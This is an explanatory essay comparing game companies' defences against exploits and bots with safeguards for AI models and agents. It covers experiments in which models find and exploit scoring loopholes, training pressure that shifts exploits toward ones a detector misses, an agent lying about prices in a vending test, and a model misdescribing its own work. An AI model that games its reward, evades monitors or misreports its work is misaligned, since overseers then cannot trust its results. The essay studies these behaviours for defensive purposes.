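| Reinforcement learning | 61 percent | 52 percent | 52 percent |

The model is unlikely to have read about the loopholes in the fictional worlds, but it still found most of them without any extra training. Memory of famous cases therefore can't explain the whole result.

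The researchers tested several defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Making the penalties in the score up to 20 times larger | Delayed the first exploit but hardly changed how many the model found |
| Making the model's attempts less varied | Cut the share of loopholes found from 70 to 57 percent in three settings |
| Holding the model close to its starting point | Made little difference |
| Relying on the model to refuse | Worked often when the request mentioned loopholes, almost never when it asked for a high score |
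| Asking the model to criticise its own plans | Caught 37 percent of the exploits |
| Adding a rule after each exploit | New exploits kept appearing over 100 rounds |

That defence also makes the model worse at finding legitimate ideas, because its attempts vary less. The third defence, the β term from training on human ratings, probably made little difference because the exploits were close to what the model could already write.

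New rules often failed because they banned a particular wording or result but not the underlying method. Later plans then used the new rule's wording and kept the exploit. The SpaceMolt team saw something similar when the Kurarin fleet found another reason to destroy its own ships after the first fix.

The experiment only simulated the consequences of each plan. One language model worked them out, and another judged whether the plan matched a known loophole. People checked 100 of those judgements and agreed with 93. A plan that succeeds in a simulation might still fail against a suspicious official or a court. The experiment also didn't test expert review or monitoring after release, so its results don't show that those safeguards would fail.

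### When the habit spreads

A model that exploits a score in training may do the same elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of this when they gave the invented regulations to a model trained only on the real ones. Its best version found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than a model trained on the invented regulations. Picking the best version after seeing the results exaggerates the difference, as it did when Meta tried 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

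This shows that a skill learned under one set of rules carries over to another. Both tasks required a plan that scores well, so the result does not show that the model became more willing to lie to its owner or cheat in its programming work.

Williams and colleagues found mixed evidence on how far the effects of training on ratings spread. They let their trained models write out private reasoning before each answer, which the models had not done in training. The reasoning had become badly distorted and justified the harmful replies that had earned good ratings, so the training had changed more than the replies it rewarded. But the same models often did no worse on general tests of flattery and toxic language. Either most of the damage stayed within the kinds of conversation used in training, or the tests could not detect it.

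The vending machine results can't show whether rewarding models with simulated money teaches them to lie, because Andon Labs tests models after they have been trained. Lying about the price of soda would make Opus 5.5 more likely to lie in its next job only if its developer used the final balance as a reward for further training.

To separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the training, a researcher needs four measurements. These are invented figures for how often a model lies in a negotiation:

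| | Told only to run the machine | Told that only profit counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on profit | 5 percent | 20 percent |
| After training on profit | 15 percent | 45 percent |

The goal causes the rise from 5 to 20 percent, and the owner could reverse it by changing the instruction. The rise from 5 to 15 percent comes from training and would remain under any goal the owner chose. Vending-Bench measures only the top right-hand figure. The researcher would repeat all four measurements on an unrelated task, such as reporting the results of a failed program, to find out whether the habit had spread. That task should look as little like a test as possible.

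## Which safeguards worked, and which carry over to AI agents

Game companies tried ten main kinds of safeguard in these cases. The last column rates how well the evidence supports the stated result, including when the result is that the safeguard failed.

| Safeguard | Abuse it addressed | Result | Cost to honest players | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the rule | Habitat's doll trade, EVE Online's insurance fraud, SpaceMolt's repeatable missions | Ended that exploit, but players often found another | Usually small, though Blizzard's Blackmaw fix took loot from ordinary groups | Strong for EVE insurance, fair elsewhere |
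| Reversing gains | Blackmaw Hold, EVE loyalty points | Recovered some gains, but did not undo the effects on other players | Small if aimed at accounts, heavy if the company rolls back the whole game | Fair, mostly company statements |
| Holding transfers | Gold selling in World of Warcraft: Forever | Unknown | A temporary freeze for people wrongly suspected | Weak |
| Limiting trade | Gold selling in RuneScape | Gold selling fell, then returned when Jagex lifted the limits | Heavy: no large gifts, big bets or fights for loot | Fairly strong |
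| Raising the cost of an account | Disposable accounts in RuneScape, fake visits in Roblox | Probably made bots less profitable | Newcomers pay or wait | Weak, mostly forecasts and arithmetic |
| Mass bans | Bots in RuneScape and EVE | Removed many bots, which later came back | Some wrongful bans, higher prices for buyers | Strong on both points |
| Official exchanges | Illicit sales of RuneScape gold and ISK | Took some of the trade, but illicit sellers survived | Real money buys an advantage | Weak, from the companies that profit |
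| Changing or withdrawing a score | Bought votes and visits in Second Life | Withdrawing a score ended the abuse, changing it moved the abuse elsewhere | Honest venues lost income | Fair, from residents and reporters |
| Checked human judges | Cheating in Counter-Strike | No wrongful convictions in Valve's test cases | Reviewers' time, slower decisions | Fair, because Valve did not give the number of tests |
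| Public statistics | Exploits in EVE | Helped to judge repairs, but missed the reactor bug for a year | Almost none | Strong, mainly on the limits |

No company got rid of bots for good. The safeguards differ more in how they affected other people than in how well they worked. Correcting Habitat's prices affected only the doll traders, while RuneScape's trade limits affected anyone who wanted to give a friend a large present. Jagex's later limit was a better compromise because it applied only to new free accounts.

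The most convincing evidence comes from safeguards that were temporary, such as RuneScape's trade limits and the bans that CCP let run out in EVE, because we can see what changed both when they began and when they ended.

Even a narrowly targeted fix can lose a company goodwill. In *Rubicite Breastplate*, an essay on the online game Asheron's Call, Burke notes that players generally strongly criticise "nerfs", sudden rule changes that weaken their characters. Crude rules are worse. According to GamesRadar's *All that glitters*, Blizzard once barred foreign internet addresses from its American servers, which shut out honest players abroad but not the farmers, who found a way in.

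### Finding bots in server logs

Bans, holds and reversals require the company to know which accounts to act against. Game servers record kills, trades and messages, and researchers have searched these logs for repetitive behaviour and suspicious links between accounts.

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *You Are a Game Bot!*, measured repetition in three games run by the Korean company NCSOFT: Lineage, Aion and Blade & Soul. Their method has four steps:

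1. Divide a week of a character's log into five-minute periods and count each type of event in each period.
2. Turn each period's counts into one number, which is higher when the character does many things about equally often.
3. Calculate σ, the standard deviation of these numbers, which shows how much they vary.
4. Calculate self-similarity as H = 1 − σ/2.

Suppose the log covers only kills, items collected, trades and chat messages. A bot that makes ten kills and collects ten items in every period scores 0.71 each time, so σ is 0 and H is 1. A person might do the same in the first period, only chat in the second, and do all four equally often in the third. That person scores 0.71, 0.5 and 1, which gives an H of about 0.9.

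Characters that have hardly been played also look repetitive, so the detector also uses 13 other measures, such as playing time and the number of trades. To test it, NCSOFT's staff watched sample characters while invisible in the game. The researchers kept only the cases where at least two observers agreed, leaving 650 bots and 549 people. Given a random bot and a random person, the detector scores the bot higher 94.6 percent of the time in Lineage, 99.4 percent in Aion and 94.0 percent in Blade & Soul.

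The false positive rate depends on how high a score the company requires before it acts, so these figures don't show it. The researchers do not give a rate for the live games, where the company used the system to block more than 15,000 bots. They added a filter to protect honest players, for example by acting only on suspects who shared an internet address with other bots or had spent little money. The spending test protects honest players less if they can't afford to buy much.

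The study also shows how an account fee can help detect bots. A Lineage subscription cost $25 a month, the price of about 6 million gold, and a bot earned at most 50,000 gold an hour. A bot had to run for at least 120 hours a month to cover its fee, so it left a long record of repetitive play. On a new server, gold sold for at least ten times as much, so 12 hours were enough. Many bots appeared there, but they played too little for the detector to classify them reliably.

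Bots and games both change, so the system compares its latest scores with earlier ones and retrains itself when they no longer follow the same pattern. Staff still have to watch new characters to provide training examples, as Valve's reviewers do for VACnet.

*Multimodal game bot detection using user behavioral characteristics* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) used a larger sample from Aion, with 88 days of logs for 49,739 characters. The company had identified 7,702 of them as bots. The paper's best method combined 62 measures of what characters did and whom they dealt with. For instance, 60 percent of the bots harvested more than 5,000 items in a day, while people almost never harvested 1,000.

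The method classified 96.1 percent of the characters correctly, but labelling every character a person would have been right 84.5 percent of the time. It found 74.2 percent of the bots and wrongly flagged about 0.5 percent of the people, or roughly 200 characters. The researchers judged it against the company's own list of banned accounts, so any bot the company had missed counted as a person. They did find apparent bots among the supposed false positives.

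### Following the gold

Some studies look at links between accounts instead. *Trust Amongst Rogues?*, by Ahmad, Keegan and colleagues, uses records of which characters let others into their houses on one EverQuest II server from January to September 2006. The operator had banned 151 of the 12,667 accounts for gold farming. Known farmers rarely gave one another access. They gave it mainly to well-connected characters the operator had not banned, whom the researchers call affiliates.

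The affiliates may have been farmers who hadn't been caught, or trusted go-betweens who distributed the goods. The researchers labelled them through "guilt by association" and had no independent way to check the label, so the study gives no false positive rate. A company could reasonably use such links to decide whom to investigate, but not whom to ban, because an honest player can also be friends with a farmer.

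These go-betweens help to explain why farming survives bans. *Dark Gold* (Keegan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2010) compared a gold-farming network in EverQuest II with a Canadian drug-trafficking ring. In both, people with many connections dealt mainly with people who had few, according to The Escapist's *Gold Farmers Mimic Behavior of Drug Dealers*. The researchers simulated removing members, both at random and deliberately, and each network held together through many removals before breaking apart.

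Handing over the gold still leaves a record. In *What Can Free Money Tell Us on the Virtual Black Market?*, Woo, Kwon and colleagues (2011) searched a month of trading records for "free money", meaning transfers for which the giver got nothing back. Gifts between friends look the same, so other evidence helps to tell them apart. A game administrator told The Escapist about four suspects who all passed gold to the same low-level character within 24 hours. That character's account used the same credit card as one of the suspects.

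### How many honest players a 99 percent accurate detector flags

Suppose 2 percent of a game's 100,000 accounts are bots, and a detector correctly classifies 99 percent of bots and 99 percent of honest players. It flags 1,980 of the 2,000 bots, but also 980 of the 98,000 honest players.

Now suppose the company also requires a second, independent sign, such as a shared credit card. This sign appears in 90 percent of the flagged bots but only 5 percent of the flagged people.

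| | Bots flagged | Honest players flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,980 | 980 | 33 percent |
| Detector and second sign | 1,782 | 49 | 3 percent |

The second check misses another 198 bots but spares 931 honest players. It works this well only if the two signs are independent. A second program that also looks for repetitive play would flag many of the same honest players.

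In the Aion sample, where 15 percent of characters were bots, about 96 percent of the characters that Kang and colleagues' method flagged really were bots. With the same error rates in a game where 2 percent of accounts are bots, about 75 percent of flagged accounts would be bots. Two percent is a realistic share. CCP banned about 2 percent of EVE accounts in June 2009, and the EverQuest II operator had banned 1.2 percent of accounts. An early World of Warcraft purge banned 5,400 accounts and suspended 10,700, together about 0.3 percent of subscribers, according to Network Computing's *World Of Warcraft Purges Thousands Of Cheaters*.

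Repeated checks lead to more false accusations. If a 99 percent accurate detector runs every week and its mistakes are random, an honest player has a 41 percent chance of being falsely accused at least once in a year. In practice, the mistakes would probably fall on the same unusual players again and again, which would harm fewer people but harm each of them much more.

### Telling language models from people

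Game-bot detectors rely heavily on spotting repetition, but a language model can vary its behaviour. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude used a web browser. They tested four detectors that could label a session only "human" or "bot", and three of them classified 30 to 39 percent of the agent's sessions as human. After the researchers added "agent" as a third label and retrained the detectors, the detectors identified every agent session in the test.

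That perfect score may not carry over to an agent that plays by sending text commands, as in SpaceMolt, because the clues came from the software that controlled the browser, not from the way the model reasons. The people in the comparison were also solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, while the agent filled in forms and read pages, so some of the difference between them may have come from the tasks.

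Other studies also found detectable differences between agents and people. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, 2026) distinguished all six web agents it tested from people and from one another. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) compared people, scripts and agents on the same three shopping tasks and classified an average of 95.8 percent of visits correctly. Its sample had 720 visits but only 12 people, too few to represent all the ways people shop. An error rate of about 4 percent is also too high for automatic bans when agents are rare.

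Xu and Li focus mainly on websites that welcome agents but want to keep out simple scripts. They propose asking each visitor a reading-comprehension question about a long, automatically generated report. Eight language models answered 96.5 percent of such questions correctly. A correct answer is evidence that a model took part, but it does not identify the owner, so a hundred agents with one owner could all pass. A signed digital identity shows who vouches for the visitor, but not whether the visitor is a model or a script. A forum such as Moltbook would need both checks, as well as a limit on votes per owner.

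People's ability to spot AI players depends on what they can see. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils played a live game in which some of the players were language models. The pupils scored 86.7 percent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The best score from a language model on the same task was 68.4 percent, barely above the 65.1 percent it would have got by calling everyone human. The pupils could use their shared knowledge of one another and their surroundings. Participants in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) had to judge mainly from a player's moves, and they identified the AI in only 39 percent of trials, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

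Behaviour alone can't always distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary program. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised agents on office computers, paired an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script in the same way and differed only in the outside service it contacted. A detector that looked only at behaviour had to flag both or neither. A game company usually can't see what services a player's computer contacts, so where agents are allowed to play, it makes more sense to regulate what an account does and who owns it.

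### How agents differ from players

| | Human player | Model in training | Deployed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a ban threatens | Years of progress and contact with friends | Nothing, unless it lowers the score | The owner's income, account or deposit |
| Cost of another participant | A fee, and hours of play | The computing cost of another attempt | Little more than the running cost |
| Undoing a mistake | A rollback erases other players' progress | The developer returns to a saved model | Often impossible once outsiders are involved |
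| Evidence of intent | Conduct and perhaps chat messages | The whole attempt, including any written reasoning | Instructions, notes and actions, if someone keeps them |

These differences make some safeguards stronger for agents than they were for players, and others much weaker. They also mean a safeguard may work in training but fail in deployment, or the reverse.

### Training: repairs are cheap, threats do little

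An AI developer can test a fix far better than a game company can. Jagex took three years and a referendum to compare its game with and without trade limits. An AI developer can train two copies of the same model, one on the old reward and one on the new, and compare them the same week. Companies can rarely run such experiments on a live game, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling*. They therefore simulated an economy, using language models to play characters based on real players' records. The simulated players took up different roles and prices moved plausibly, but that doesn't show that the simulation would predict a new exploit.

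One clean training run proves little if an exploit is rare. If the exploit appears in one run out of 20, a developer needs 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The largest models are too expensive to train that often, so the developer must rely on smaller ones, which may not find the same exploits.

Rollbacks also work better in training than in games, because no honest players lose their progress. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update before it understood how training had changed the model.

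Bans have no real equivalent here. A gold farmer who hears about a wave of bans may stop before being caught, but a penalty in training changes the model only through attempts that the penalty actually reaches. Suppose an honest attempt earns 5 points. An exploit earns 10 if the detector misses it and loses 10 if the detector catches it:

- A blatant exploit that the detector catches half the time earns 0 on average.
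- A subtle one that it catches a tenth of the time earns 8.

If a detector's verdict is part of the reward, training would move the model from blatant exploits towards subtle ones, and the detector would raise fewer alarms while the cheating continued. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they removed bad conversations from the training data, which sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Developers should keep at least one detector out of the reward and use it only to check the results. If that detector finds exploits, fixing the task is safer than adding the detector's verdict to the reward.

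Checking human judges carries over well to AI agents, since developers can test their raters much as Valve tested its reviewers. Per-item records carry over too. A developer can keep a record of every attempt, look at the ones that earned unusually high rewards, and find flaws in the reward, similar to a pawn machine that pays too much, before the model learns to depend on them.

### Deployment: limit the owner, and act before the money moves

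Safeguards that act before a transfer are worth more than those that act afterwards. An owner can correct a deployed agent's instructions in seconds, but that won't recover money the agent has already paid to a stranger or undo advice that someone has followed. An agent with a spending limit of $100 a day can lose at most $700 between its owner's weekly reviews of the records. A hundred copies with the same limit could lose $70,000, so the limit has to apply to all the owner's agents combined.

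Blizzard's economy hold is untested in its own game, but it suits AI agents well. A human player held by mistake loses an evening with friends, whereas an agent loses nothing by waiting an hour for a check. The delay may still inconvenience the agent's owner and customers, especially if a booking or delivery is urgent. The company can therefore hold an agent's transfers on weaker evidence than it would need for a person's, provided that someone responds quickly to mistaken holds.

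Banning an agent deters its owner if the owner has something to lose, but the model itself may have nothing at stake. As with bad ratings, the penalty must still apply when the owner opens a new account. A deposit achieves this without detecting alternate accounts, because the owner must pay it again for each one. Like entry fees, deposits favour rich owners.

An agent can leave much fuller records than a player. Blizzard had to guess whether a Blackmaw farmer had realised the loot was a mistake, but an agent's instructions, notes and written reasoning may show whether it did. However, the owner usually holds these records and may be the person under investigation. A model's account of its own work can also be wrong, as when Fable 5.2 misdescribed its programs. The company should keep its own log of the agent's actions on a system that neither the agent nor its owner can edit, and treat the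 written reasoning as supporting evidence.

Official exchanges are the hardest safeguard to adapt. Bonds worked, to the extent they did, because they gave impatient players a legal way to buy gold. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a legitimate route to its goal that gains it more than the exploit would, such as a reward for reporting a fault. A deployed agent will take that route only if it knows about the reward and the reward counts towards the goal set in its instructions.

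### Keeping agents' money apart from people's

All these safeguards apply to particular agents or owners. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen if very large numbers of agents trade with one another. They call the result a "sandbox economy" and classify it by whether it arises by accident or by design, and by how permeable it is, meaning how easily events in it affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect a huge, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless there is a change of course.

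Their main fear about a permeable boundary is that a crisis among agents could spread to people before anyone can react. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. Among other measures, they suggest giving agents their own currency, with some human oversight wherever it can be exchanged for ordinary money. Riskier uses might start in a sealed test environment. They don't propose sealing everything permanently, because an agent economy that couldn't affect the outside world would be useless.

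An online game company designs its currency, controls every account and can forbid players to sell the currency for dollars, but players have sold it anyway. Buyers pay outside the game, and Lee, Woo and colleagues (2018) explain in *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* that the transfer inside the game looks like a gift.

Owners of AI agents could also bypass an official exchange. Suppose the exchange sells agent credits for $1.00 each and buys them back for $0.90. Two owners who trade privately at $0.95 each gain 5 cents per credit, or $500 on 10,000 credits. The buyer pays the seller through an ordinary bank, and the seller's agent sends the credits to the buyer's agent as a gift. Staff who watch only the official exchange would see neither transfer. The wider the gap between the official prices, or the longer the wait for approval, the more the owners gain by avoiding the exchange.

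The companies that run an agent economy would therefore also have to watch transfers inside it, especially large ones with nothing given in return. RuneScape's experience suggests that strict limits on such transfers can work, but they would also block useful ones. In one of Tomašev and colleagues' examples, two agents want the same holiday accommodation for their users, and one gives way in return for a payment in agent currency. The payment buys a concession, which wouldn't be on any price list, so it would count as a suspicious gift under a rule like Jagex's.

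The example also shows why a separate currency gives only partial protection. Game gold bought little of importance outside the game, but the agents' credits determine who gets a real room. If a fault made the agents bid wildly, people could lose their bookings even if nobody had exchanged credits for dollars.

That may be why leaks in games did so little damage to the wider economy. When EBANK froze withdrawals, it owed over a trillion ISK more than it had. At the price Ricdic got for the ISK he stole, the shortfall was worth about 32,000 Australian dollars. Players could sell ISK for real money, but a banking crisis in EVE could hardly hurt anyone who didn't play. An agent economy that handled people's wages and rent would not have this protection, whatever its currency was called.

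An agent economy would also be harder to control than a game. Jagex could change the rules for every RuneScape account at once, and it still gave up its trade limits when players voted against them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single actor decides how permeable an agent economy is. A platform that delays transfers may lose customers to one that doesn't, so platforms would need to agree on common limits or a government would have to impose them.

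Separation may still be worthwhile, but the games show that a ban on exchange won't achieve it. At RuneScape's lowest trade limit, a large delivery took days, which gave Jagex time to notice even when it couldn't prevent the sale. If an agent platform knows which agents belong to which owner, limiting how much each owner's agents can move in a day would give it the same chance to notice. Such limits would slow private deals as much as official ones.
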